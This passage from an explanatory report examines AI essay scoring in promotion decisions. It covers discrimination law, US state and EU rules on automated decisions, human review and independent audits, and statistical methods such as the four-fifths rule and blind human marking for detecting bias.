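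Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. The Australian committees' decisions were final, and the agency had to comply. A manager has much less freedom if accepting the model's score takes one click but changing it requires a written justification to a director. Requiring a short reason for every decision, including keeping the score, would remove that imbalance.

An appeal needs a reader who took no part in the first decision. An appeal may also reveal a fault that affected other people. If one candidate shows that the software dropped her last paragraph, the company should check all 200 transcriptions, because most of the others affected won't know they have grounds to complain. Australian public servants are responsible for finding out about their right to a review, and the Merit Protection Commissioner argued that their employers should have to tell them.

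## What the law requires when AI scores affect promotion

An employee can demand reasons for a mark or a second reader only if a law or an agreement gives her that right. Several laws written for AI scoring were not yet in effect in December 2026. Older laws against discrimination already apply to a model's score as they do to a paper test.

### Discrimination

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It covers intentional discrimination, such as telling a model to favour men, and adverse impact, where a test disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. A test with an adverse impact is unlawful unless the employer shows that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, employees can win if they identify an equally good method with less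 adverse impact and the employer refuses to adopt it.

Adverse impact fits most faults in model raters better, because nobody intends them. In the company with 200 candidates, the model passed a smaller share of second-language writers. Title VII does not protect first language as such, so the candidates would have to show a gap by national origin or race. Those groups would probably overlap with the language groups, but not perfectly.

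Two of the Supreme Court's main rulings on adverse impact concerned promotion examinations. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), state employees who wanted to become supervisors had to pass a written test. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The state then promoted enough of the Black candidates who passed that 23% of all Black candidates were promoted, compared with 13.5% of white candidates. The Court held 5–4 that this did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects individuals and the Black candidates who failed had lost their chance at promotion. If an employer uses a model's score to screen candidates before interviews and the score creates a gap in pass rates, the employer therefore has to justify the screening itself and can't make up for the gap by balancing the numbers at the interview stage.

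Under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employer also risks liability if it discards results because pass rates differ by race. In New Haven, 118 firefighters took examinations for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant's examination, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The city feared a lawsuit and discarded the results of both examinations, and firefighters who had passed sued. The Court held, again by five to four, that discarding results because of the candidates' race was intentional discrimination. An employer may do so only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for adverse impact, and a gap in pass rates alone is not enough.

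Suppose the company discovers the gap in pass rates after announcing the AI scores. If that gap were its only evidence, the company would be in much the same position as New Haven. But it also has the examiners' marks, under which both groups passed at the same rate. Those marks are much better evidence than the gap alone, because they suggest that the model marked some essays wrongly and that a fairer method was available.

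The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, sex or another characteristic that Title VII protects, so the company can't give one group five extra points. A separate severity correction for each national-origin group would probably break this rule too. It is safer to correct a fault in the model's grading across all essays, for example by reversing every deduction for phrasing that the rubric does not mention. *Ricci* also allows employers to consider fairness between groups when they design a test, so they have good reason to try out a model before the examination.

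The federal government has largely stopped pursuing adverse-impact cases. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give them low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then moved to close pending complaints based only on adverse impact by the end of September 2025. Neither step changed the statute, so employees can still file a complaint, obtain permission to sue and go to court on their own. But they lose an investigator who can demand records, and rejected candidates rarely know the pass rates of different groups. Employees who win an adverse-impact case can receive a promotion or back pay, but not the additional damages available for intentional discrimination, so fewer lawyers may take these cases.

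Recent Supreme Court rulings have increased the legal risk for employers that use AI in reviews, according to lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025). *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), for example, requires an employee who challenges a transfer to show only some harm, not significant harm. Lauren Hicks, who represents employers, points out that a biased review also affects later decisions on pay, bonuses and layoffs.

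Since January 2026, Illinois has expressly forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in promotion and other employment decisions. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but a replacement signed in May 2026 drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies. In the EU, equality law already forbids unjustified indirect discrimination, a concept close to adverse impact.

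### Proof that the test is job-related

Under Title VII, an employer has to prove that a test is job-related only after someone has shown that groups pass it at different rates. A badly designed examination that fails every group at the same rate can therefore be lawful. Federal guidelines from 1978 described three kinds of proof: that the test samples the work, that its scores predict job performance, or that it measures a trait the job requires.

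In *Ricci*, the firm that wrote the examinations had interviewed serving officers and ridden along with them on duty, and the Court accepted that the examinations were job-related. An employer that uses a language model to grade answers would have to show that the grading is job-related as well as the questions. Asking how to help older subordinates may be a good question for future managers, but if the model deducts points for non-native phrasing, the score partly measures phrasing rather than managerial skill. A vendor's general accuracy figure would be weak evidence that the grading is valid for a particular job.

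Employees may also find it easier to propose a better alternative to a model than to a traditional examination. An employer can reword a prompt, score content separately from style or try another model within days. Testing these changes costs little, so an employer can't easily claim that looking for an alternative is too expensive.

US federal agencies have a stricter duty. Their personnel regulations require them to base their methods for appointments and competitive promotions on a job analysis, whether or not anyone has found a gap. Kupor (2026), the director of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), reminds agencies in the memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that this requirement still applies when AI assists with a step in hiring.

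The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires evidence about a system before anyone complains. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include deciding promotions and evaluating workers' performance. The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include tools that support promotion decisions without making them, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* adds that freelancers and platform workers are covered too.

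The provider, usually the company that develops or sells the system, must manage the system's risks, check its data for bias, document it and ensure that it is appropriately accurate. The employer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. Meeting these requirements is not quite the same as proving that an examination suits a job, because a system could mark essays accurately even if the employer should not be using essays to select managers.

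These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private employer that introduces a model rater in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change. The severity shifts described earlier are a reason to treat it as one, but the regulation does not settle the question.

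### Notice and explanation

Illinois requires employers to tell employees when they use AI in promotion decisions. New York City requires employers to give at least ten business days' notice before using an automated tool covered by its bias-audit law. When the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems begin, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using one.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, sets more detailed duties for decisions from 1 January 2027. An employer must give notice before it uses software that "materially influences" an important decision. If the result is unfavourable, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request more information, including the software's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data the software used. The version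 matters because a new one may mark more severely.

This list doesn't include the prompt or the model's reply. IBM Japan's settlement with its union goes further and covers the AI's proposal itself. Colorado employees can ask to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but the law exempts "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A candidate whose last paragraph disappeared in transcription might get the text restored, but she would then need a human review to change the mark.

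It is not entirely clear whether the Colorado law covers promotion. Its definition refers to employment opportunities that create or may create an employer–employee relationship, and someone seeking promotion already has one. But the law expressly protects employees and covers decisions about pay. The law firm Littler says it appears to cover internal as well as external hiring, and another firm, Proskauer, advises employers to check the tools they use for promotion and performance management.

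In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since 2018 given people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people must get an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. A fluent explanation written by a language model may not be enough either if it leaves out what influenced the score.

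### Human review

A manager's signature can take a decision outside some of these laws, but not as reliably as many employers assume. The GDPR restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when they are necessary for a contract, and must usually let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), which concerned credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. An employer whose manager approves every essay score without review would therefore have a weak defence.

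From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations give employees rights to notice, access and, with exceptions, an opt-out when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including promotion. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. They also apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, so many automated systems may fall outside them, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*.

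In Colorado, the law applies to the software if its score affected the result, even when a person was also involved in the decision. Employees can request a review by someone who has authority to change the decision, is trained for the task, considers the primary evidence and does not default to the software's output. For an essay, this should mean that the reviewer reads the essay. But an employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A large employer that fails thousands of candidates might argue that reading every disputed essay is too expensive, even though it chose to examine so many people by essay.

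The EU's AI Act is the strictest on this point. According to the European Commission's draft, human involvement alone cannot change a system's high-risk classification. Providers can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's work performance, so a system that scores employees will rarely qualify for the exemption.

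US federal agencies have a more flexible test. An April 2025 policy from the White House budget office (OMB) requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. The policy presumes that AI used for hiring, promotion, pay or performance management is high-impact. Kupor's memo of 27 August 2026 gives agencies detailed guidance on overcoming this presumption for hiring, but not for promotion or performance management. The line between hiring and promotion is unclear, however, because federal employees often win promotion by applying for an advertised post, and the memo's table mentions promotion in its discussion of tools that compare candidates for selection.

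Kupor describes the test as "functional, not formal". A human signature does not count if the official merely accepted the AI's output. An official must be able to trace each AI score to the marking plan and the applicant's answers, and confirm that the plan yields that score. If no official can do this and the AI is the only scorer, the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

An official would in effect have to mark the essay again to confirm that the plan yields 68 rather than 72. An agency that applied the test properly would therefore save little of the examiners' time, while one that simply accepted the model's explanation could avoid the safeguards without any real check.

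Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, raises a related objection in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). He welcomes the clearer instructions but warns that a tool can have a large effect on a result and still escape the safeguards, which include testing before use and monitoring for adverse effects. OPM argues that personnel staff fail to act without clear rules, while hiring takes an average of 87 days. Both points can be true, since a clear rule can still exempt tools that need testing.

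Some employers set stricter rules for themselves. According to Bloomberg Government, JPMorgan Chase lets managers use an internal chatbot to help with evaluations, but its guidelines forbid using it to assign performance scores or decide promotions.

### Independent audits

Unusually, New York City bars employers from using a covered tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The rule, Local Law 144, has been enforced since July 2023 and also requires the employer to publish a summary of the audit. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but does not have to check whether the scores are accurate or fair to second-language writers.

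The law covers a score only if it is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. An employer can avoid coverage by giving an AI essay score and an interview equal weight. This may help explain why so few audits have appeared. Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell which of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and those that use no covered tool don't have to publish anything.

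Enforcement has also been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The EU's AI Act will require an assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, but providers of employment systems can carry it out themselves. The 2026 amendment allows employers that want to do their own checks to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. Without data on ethnicity, an employer often can't tell whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group.

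Colorado and Illinois don't require independent audits, but lawyers who advise employers still recommend them. David Walton of the law firm Fisher Phillips told Bloomberg Government that an employer should adjust or remove any feature that could cause an adverse impact. An audit can also give employees evidence for a lawsuit if the employer finds a gap between groups and does nothing about it. That risk may discourage employers from auditing unless a law requires it.

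### Vendor or employer?

Under US discrimination law, an employer can't avoid responsibility for a test by buying it from a vendor. Whether the vendor is also liable is less settled. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a claim against the personnel-software company Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. In 2025 the court let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a collective action. These were preliminary rulings about hiring and did not establish that the software discriminated.

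The argument for making vendors liable is that they know the product best and can correct a fault for every customer at once. But the employer chooses the question, the cut-off and what goes into the prompt. Even if a vendor has tested its product carefully, a customer might add employees' old ratings to every essay.

Colorado's law divides liability for discrimination between developer and employer according to their fault. A developer is liable only if the employer used the product in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Contracts that make one side pay for the other's discrimination are generally void. Developers must also tell employers about the product's known limitations and about updates likely to change its results. Draft regulations from August 2026 would extend duties to "midstream" developers, according to Byte Back (2026), a law blog. Such developers could include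 a company that builds personnel software on another company's language model.

If a manager pastes employees' reports into a general chatbot to score them, the employer may bear all the liability. Under Colorado's rule, the chatbot's developer is not liable if it did not offer the chatbot for promotion decisions. In the EU, a company that repurposes a general AI system for a high-risk use can become the provider and take on the provider's duties once those duties apply.

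### Disputes over cost and timing

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. His office published a draft in August and an interim version in October, and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that companies would have almost no time to prepare. His *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* asked for at least twelve months to prepare after the final rules were issued, a grace period or a staged start. He also complained that nobody had calculated the cost of compliance.

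The complaint about timing is reasonable for the detailed rules, but companies have known the main duties since May. Crenshaw's proposed staged start would also begin with meaningful human review, so even the Chamber treats that duty as one of the most important. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considers too vague to rely on. Consumer groups, including EPIC, have asked for stronger rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the law.

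The new duties may not be strictly enforced. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would require 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### An essay score that a manager can override

Suppose a model gives a candidate's essay 66, four points below the cut-off, and a manager can override the result. One manager approves the score without opening the essay. Another reads the essay, considers the score along with the candidate's interview and record, also decides against promotion, and writes down her own reasons. The table compares how the rules would probably apply where each is in force.

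| Rule | Manager approves without reading | Manager reads and decides |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Applies if the process causes an unjustified gap | Same |
| Illinois notice duty | Applies | Applies |
| New York City audit law | Applies | Only if the score outweighs every other factor or overrides her |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Applies, if the law covers promotion | Same, if the score affected her decision |
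| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Apply to covered businesses | Do not apply |
| GDPR limits on automated decisions | Apply | Do not apply |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Apply to new systems | Apply to new systems |
| US federal high-impact policy | Applies to agencies | Probably does not apply, if the agency documents her review |

If managers override a failing score of 66 mostly for men, the overrides may be discriminatory even if the model's scores were not. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), another promotion case, the Supreme Court ruled that employees can challenge the adverse impact of managers' discretionary decisions, just as they can challenge the adverse impact of tests.

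A scoring error is harder to challenge when it isn't discriminatory. Suppose a candidate's essay deserved 72 but got a lower score from a model that marks all groups equally harshly. She would have no claim under Title VII, and a New York City bias audit could find no problem with the tool. In Colorado she could request a human review, and in the EU she could contest the result if her manager had accepted the score without reviewing it. In most US states, her only recourse would be any appeal that her employer or a union contract provides.

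## Auditing and safeguards: how to test a scoring system and what reduces the harm

Testing a scoring system on essays that people have marked independently lets an employer find many errors before anyone has to appeal. Most of the expense of testing is the human marking. The test has to cover the prompt, the rubric, the transcription software and the cut-off as well as the model, because a fault in any of them can fail someone who should have passed.

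### Deciding what the score should measure

An audit needs a written statement of what the score is meant to measure. The company with 200 candidates might write that its essay measures whether someone can analyse a staffing problem and propose a workable plan in prose that colleagues can follow. It would then list what should not affect the score, such as idiomatic phrasing, past ratings and length beyond the required minimum. The company should also decide in advance how large a fault would lead it to change the system, because otherwise it can explain away almost any result.

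The statement should specify whether the score will be used to screen candidates or to rank them. Under US federal guidelines from 1978, evidence that is enough to justify a pass–fail test may not be enough to justify ranking. The EEOC (2024), which enforces Title VII, still lists these guidelines among its regulations. A model that reliably separates very poor essays from decent ones may be nearly useless for choosing between the twentieth and thirtieth best.

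The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) publishes principles for validating selection procedures, and SIOP (2024) states that they apply to promotion procedures that use AI. According to Holistic AI, which sells AI auditing, SIOP's 2023 recommendations on AI-based assessments call for scores that predict job performance, stay consistent on a retest, measure job-related characteristics and are fair. The recommendations also cover how employers use the assessments and reach decisions.

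The other main reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three US associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish jointly. NCME, one of the three, calls it the gold standard in *Testing Standards*. The current edition dates from 2014, before employers could use language models as raters. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, lists coverage of AI and automation among respondents' requests for the next edition. Until that edition appears, employers have to apply general principles of validity to a kind of rater that the current one was not written for.

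### Marking a sample blind

Trained examiners then mark a sample of essays without seeing the model's scores, the writers' names or their groups. *Machines Imitating Humans*, by Nesbitt and Quesen, describes the well-developed routine for this in US school testing. Experienced markers first agree on sample papers for each score level, and other markers train on these. Two markers score some of the papers to check whether they agree. Organisers also slip papers with known scores into the pile to check whether a marker has become stricter or more lenient.

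The sample should include more essays from small groups than a random sample would. If only 10 of the 200 candidates belong to a group, a random sample of 60 will contain about three of their essays, too few to draw conclusions from. The company could instead have examiners mark all ten. When calculating averages for all candidates, it would then have to weight the results so that the small group does not count for more than its share.

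With both sets of marks, the company can compare their overall level and ranking by calculating severity and correlation. It also has to repeat both calculations for each group and check the size and direction of the errors, because the overall figures don't show whether the errors fall mainly on one group.

Nesbitt and Quesen mention, as an example, a strict threshold that flags a problem when human and machine averages differ by more than 0.10 standard deviations. That is one point in the company's second examination, where marks had a standard deviation of 10. With a cut-off near the average, a one-point difference changes the result for about 4% of candidates.

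However, the one-point threshold is hard to apply to a group of 80. If the model's marks typically differ from the examiners' by 8 points in either direction, chance alone will typically move the average difference for 80 essays by about 0.9 points (the standard error). A model with no skew would therefore exceed the threshold in about a quarter of audits, so exceeding it is a reason to mark more essays but does not prove a fault.

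As Nesbitt and Quesen point out, the comparison also fails if the human marks are biased. They recommend training markers to recognise bias and writing rubrics that accept different ways of answering well. For example, the rubric for a question about older subordinates could accept both talking frankly with each of them and working through a respected senior colleague, if both would solve the problem.

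### Rescoring the same work and changing one detail

The company can measure noise by having the model score the same essays more than once. Scoring fifty essays ten times each would show how much the marks vary and how many candidates near the cut-off pass only in some runs. This test doesn't measure whether the marks are right.

Before the company runs counterfactual tests, it needs to know how much the marks vary when the same essay is scored repeatedly. If repeated marks have a standard deviation of 4 points, scoring 50 essays once with last year's rating attached and once without gives an average effect with a standard error of 0.8 points. An effect of 2 points would then be fairly easy to distinguish from noise. Testing 50 different essays is better than scoring one essay 50 times, because the rating may affect the mark for a vague essay but not for a precise one.

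Auditors should test changes to an essay that could really happen at the company, such as attaching a manager's comment, replacing the writer's name, correcting non-native phrasing or having a chatbot polish the prose. An editor has to confirm that each reworded essay still makes the same argument. Auditors can also add something meaningless, such as a line about the weather, for comparison.

Counterfactual tests give the best evidence that a particular detail causes a change in the score, but they find only the influences someone thought to test. An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects in different groups, for example if a director's praise raises marks for sales staff and lowers them for engineers.

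### Pass rates in the 200-candidate example

Suppose the company has corrected its model's severity, and the model passes 116 of the 200 candidates in the second examination. In group A, 78 of 120 pass (65%). In group B, 38 of 80 pass (47.5%). Auditors usually start with the impact ratio:

impact ratio = lower pass rate ÷ higher pass rate = 47.5% ÷ 65% = 0.73

Under the 1978 guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which is why people call this the four-fifths rule. According to National Law Review, a US legal news site, some courts also ask whether the difference is at least two standard deviations from what chance would produce. The calculation uses the overall pass rate, 58%:

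standard error = √(0.58 × 0.42 × (1/120 + 1/80)) = 0.071

difference ÷ standard error = (0.65 − 0.475) ÷ 0.071 = 2.5

If both groups had the same chance of passing, a difference this large in either direction would occur in about one examination in 70. The evidence of a real gap is therefore fairly strong, though the size of the gap is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.56 to 0.95, and four more passes in group B would have raised the ratio to 0.81.

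The ratio also depends on the cut-off. Pass rates of 65% and 47.5% would result if the two groups' marks followed bell curves with averages of 73.9 and 69.4. With the same marks, the ratio would be about 0.90 at a cut-off of 60, which is above four-fifths, and about 0.53 at a cut-off of 80. An employer could therefore satisfy the rule by lowering the standard for everyone while the model kept marking one group too low.

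Watkins and Chen, in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise AI researchers for treating the four-fifths ratio as the whole legal test. Under the guidelines, a gap too small to breach the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines. Its agenda scheduled the final step for November 2026 and the effective date for January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Title VII would still ban unjustified adverse impact, so employers would still have to justify a test, but without the official method for doing so.

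### What caused the gap?

A ratio of 0.73 could result from a problem with the model, the rubric or employees' opportunities before the examination, and the ratio alone doesn't show which. The model might deduct points for phrasing common in group B. The rubric might reward familiarity with head-office procedures that have little to do with the higher post. Or managers might have given group B fewer chances to run projects, so its members had less experience to write about.

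Having examiners mark the same essays blind helps to separate these explanations. If the examiners give both groups an average of 73.9 while the model gives group B 69.4, the model is the likely cause of the gap. In that case, about 52 members of group B would have passed under the examiners, compared with 38 under the model. If the examiners also give group B 69.4, the model has probably added little to the gap. The company should then look at the question, the rubric and employees' earlier opportunities, and consider whether the examiners and the model share a bias.

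Blind marks also make the test more sensitive. A 71 and a 95 count the same in a pass rate. Comparing the model's mark with the examiners' on each essay uses the whole scale and removes much of the variation in essay quality. If the model's marks again differ from the examiners' by about 8 points, an error gap of 4.5 points across all 200 essays is nearly four standard errors, compared with 2.5 for the pass rates.

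If human graders' marks show the same gap between groups as the model's, the company can compare marks on each criterion. A gap confined to "knowledge of procedures" may need a different remedy from one that appears on every criterion. The company might also compare candidates who have led the same number of projects. If the gap disappears, the cause is probably unequal opportunity rather than the model, but the company would still need to find out why one group led fewer projects.

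A hiring study shows that pass rates alone are hard to interpret. Anzenberg, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, had nine general language models score about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. They removed names and other personal details from the résumés, and their example prompt includes an instruction in capital letters not to judge by race, gender and other protected attributes. They counted everyone at or above a model's median score as selected. For eight of the nine models, the lowest selection rate for any racial group was less than four-fifths of the highest, and the lowest ratio was 0.64.

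These figures show that removing names and asking for fairness does not guarantee similar results, but they don't show that the models were biased. Anzenberg and colleagues did not have experts mark the résumés blind or change one detail at a time, so differences between the résumés could explain part of the gaps. The lowest of seven groups will also tend to look bad by chance, especially if it is small. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 had a margin of error of 0.07, so the true ratio could be above 0.8. All the researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and the best ratio in the study, 0.96, came from Eightfold's own model.

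### Why small promotion rounds rarely give a clear answer

Many promotion rounds have far fewer than 200 candidates. In a department where 8 of 12 people in group A pass and 4 of 8 in group B, the ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. One more pass in group B would raise it to 0.94. The difference between the groups' pass rates is about 0.7 standard errors, well within what chance produces.

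False alarms are therefore common. If everyone in that department had a 60% chance of passing, one group's pass rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's in about 54% of rounds. Real problems are also easy to miss in small rounds, because only an enormous gap in pass rates would reach two standard errors. Even with 200 candidates, true pass rates of 65% and 47.5% would produce a gap smaller than two standard errors about three times in ten. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* similarly concludes that the rule misses many cases of discrimination and often flags fair procedures.

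Checking many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. An employer that makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one. It can reduce the risk by choosing the main comparisons in advance and treating differences found in any others as tentative until it has investigated them.

The EEOC guidelines allow an employer with few candidates to use evidence from a longer period, or from similar employers that use the procedure in the same way. Five rounds of 40 candidates provide about as much evidence as one round of 200, but only if the scoring system stayed the same. If the provider replaced the model after the third round, the combined figure mixes results from two models and does not show how the current one performs.

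With a model rater, unlike with human examiners, the company can get around this by having the current model score the essays from all five rounds and calculating the pass rates those scores would have produced. The old essays may differ from new ones, particularly if staff have since begun to write with chatbots, so the company should keep adding recent essays.

The company can reuse the same essays to repeat the audit after any change of model, prompt or rubric. Even after a small edit to the prompt, it should at least check severity, noise and errors by group. The company should withhold some of the human-marked essays from the vendor and from whoever writes the prompts. Otherwise they could adjust the system until it does well on those essays, and good results on them would no longer show how it will treat new ones.

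### Withholding names and past ratings

Removing names is easy and takes away almost nothing a rater needs to judge an essay. The likely benefit is small, because names usually had modest effects in the experiments and the prose can also indicate a writer's background. The company should still keep data on group membership in a separate file for audits. The guidelines let federal agencies infer adverse impact when an employer has kept no such data and a group is underrepresented in the job.

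Better evidence supports withholding past ratings and earlier feedback. In the call-centre experiment, earlier coaching notes changed more answers than any other cue, and leaving them out of the prompt removes that influence completely. If an appraisal form requires some of this context, the company can have the model score the work first, save that score, and then supply only the context a particular question needs.

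### Removing identity cues from the text

A more ambitious approach removes words that hint at a person's identity. Alexander, Pal and colleagues tested it on 8,992 recommendation letters for applicants to an American training programme for anaesthetists (*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, 2026). Such letters resemble a manager's comments more than an employee's own essay, since one person describes another.

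The researchers replaced the applicants' names with placeholders and trained a small language model to predict each applicant's gender. It was right 99.9% of the time, because the letters still contained words such as "he" and "Mrs". When they changed every explicitly male word to its female counterpart and retrained the model, accuracy fell to 63%. It fell to 60% when they also masked the nouns, verbs and adjectives that best indicated gender and trained the model again.

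Alexander and colleagues describe 63% accuracy as well above chance, but always answering "male" would have been right 69% of the time, because 69% of the letters were for men. Averaging the accuracy for each gender corrects for this imbalance. After the obvious words were removed, the model correctly labelled about 40% of the women's letters and 74% of the men's, an average of 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The further masking of dozens of words lowered the average only to 56%, so a weak signal remained.

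Masking has a serious drawback, because it can remove words that describe relevant experience. The words that pointed to women included "humanitarian" and "children", and those that pointed to men included "military" and "combat". "Leadership" was one of the words whose removal most often changed the model's prediction from male to female, but a promotion panel can hardly assess candidates without it. Masking also leaves incomplete sentences, which Alexander and colleagues consider more suitable for machines than for human readers.

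The researchers had no data on who got a place, so the study can't show whether the remaining cues affected any decision, which is the more important question for an employer. A rater might detect a writer's gender and ignore it, or might mark down a phrase common among women without inferring gender at all. Removing names and pronouns is reasonable, but after that an employer will usually learn more by testing whether particular wording changes the score. If it does, the employer can rewrite the rubric or change the model instead of deleting details of what the employee did.

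### Safeguards in the scoring itself

Several other measures change how the model scores instead of what it reads. Earlier sections described most of the experiments.

| Safeguard | What the tests found | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each criterion separately | Less halo in five of six models | More model calls, and each criterion needs its own severity check |
| Scoring several candidates together | Less leniency and smaller errors on short job applications | A mark can depend on who else is in the batch |
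| Calibration against human marks | Far fewer wrongful fails, but more wrongful passes | Errors on individual essays remain |
| Keeping one model version | Avoids shifts in severity between versions | Providers withdraw old versions, and old faults stay |
| Instructions to be fair | Slightly fewer changed answers in call-centre scoring | Models told to ignore style still penalised it |

Calibration and a fixed model version are the most useful of these safeguards for a promotion examination with a cut-off. Together they stop a supplier's choices from determining the pass rate, and the company can confirm that they work by rescoring essays that have already been marked. It is worth instructing the model to be fair, but this should never replace testing.

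Joint scoring is suitable when the employer wants a ranking. But it conflicts with the idea that an essay's mark should depend only on the essay, and a candidate would have trouble appealing a mark that depended partly on four colleagues' confidential essays. Rating everyone in several random batches reduces the problem but multiplies the cost of grading. The experiments mostly tested these measures one at a time, so an employer that combines them has to audit the combination.

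Using several raters helps only with errors that the raters don't share. Suppose a model's marks contain a persistent error of about 6 points for each essay and a random error of about 4 points that changes from run to run:

typical error = √(persistent error² + random error² ÷ number of runs)

Averaging ten runs of the model reduces the typical error from 7.2 points to 6.1. Adding a second model reduces it further only if that model makes different mistakes. An examiner who marks independently is a better check, especially on essays near the cut-off, but this gives up some of the savings that made the model attractive.

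An employer can also use the model for feedback only. Candidates might submit a practice essay, receive comments on each criterion and then write the real one for human examiners. The model can't fail anybody directly, and a candidate can ignore bad advice. But candidates may learn to write what the model rates highly, which will prepare them badly if their examiners prefer something else. Managers who see the practice scores may also remember them at appraisal time, so the employer should keep the scores from them. This is the most defensible use for a company with too few marked essays to run a proper audit.

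### Who should audit

A vendor has the technical knowledge to test its product but profits from a good result. The employer's own staff know the job and have access to the essays, but they may have chosen the system. An outside auditor is more independent, though less so if the employer selects the auditor, pays the fee and decides what to publish. An outside auditor who checks only selection or scoring rates, as New York City's law allows, can also miss inaccurate marks.

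The employer and an outside auditor could sensibly divide the work. The employer's staff can check severity and noise before every examination. The auditor can run the full audit before the first use and again after major changes, with access to the prompts, the original model replies, the group data and the record of appeals. Employee representatives could help choose the auditor and suggest counterfactual tests, because staff often know which kinds of work head office misunderstands.

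*人材評価における AI プロファイリングの活用* (高野, Bain and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from a University of Tokyo public policy programme, also recommends regular audits, though for hiring and job placement rather than promotion examinations. It suggests an audit by a third party with the necessary expertise, and allows that party to be the vendor that built the system. For promotion, a vendor's audit should only supplement an independent one.

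Their proposal describes six levels of automation, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. At level 0 people make every judgment, at level 2 a person checks every result, and at level 5 the system decides alone. The group recommends human involvement whenever the result goes against the wishes of the person being assessed, which is level 3. Under that rule, examiners would read the 84 failing essays in the company's second examination. At 12 minutes per essay, this would take about 17 hours, compared with 40 hours for all 200.

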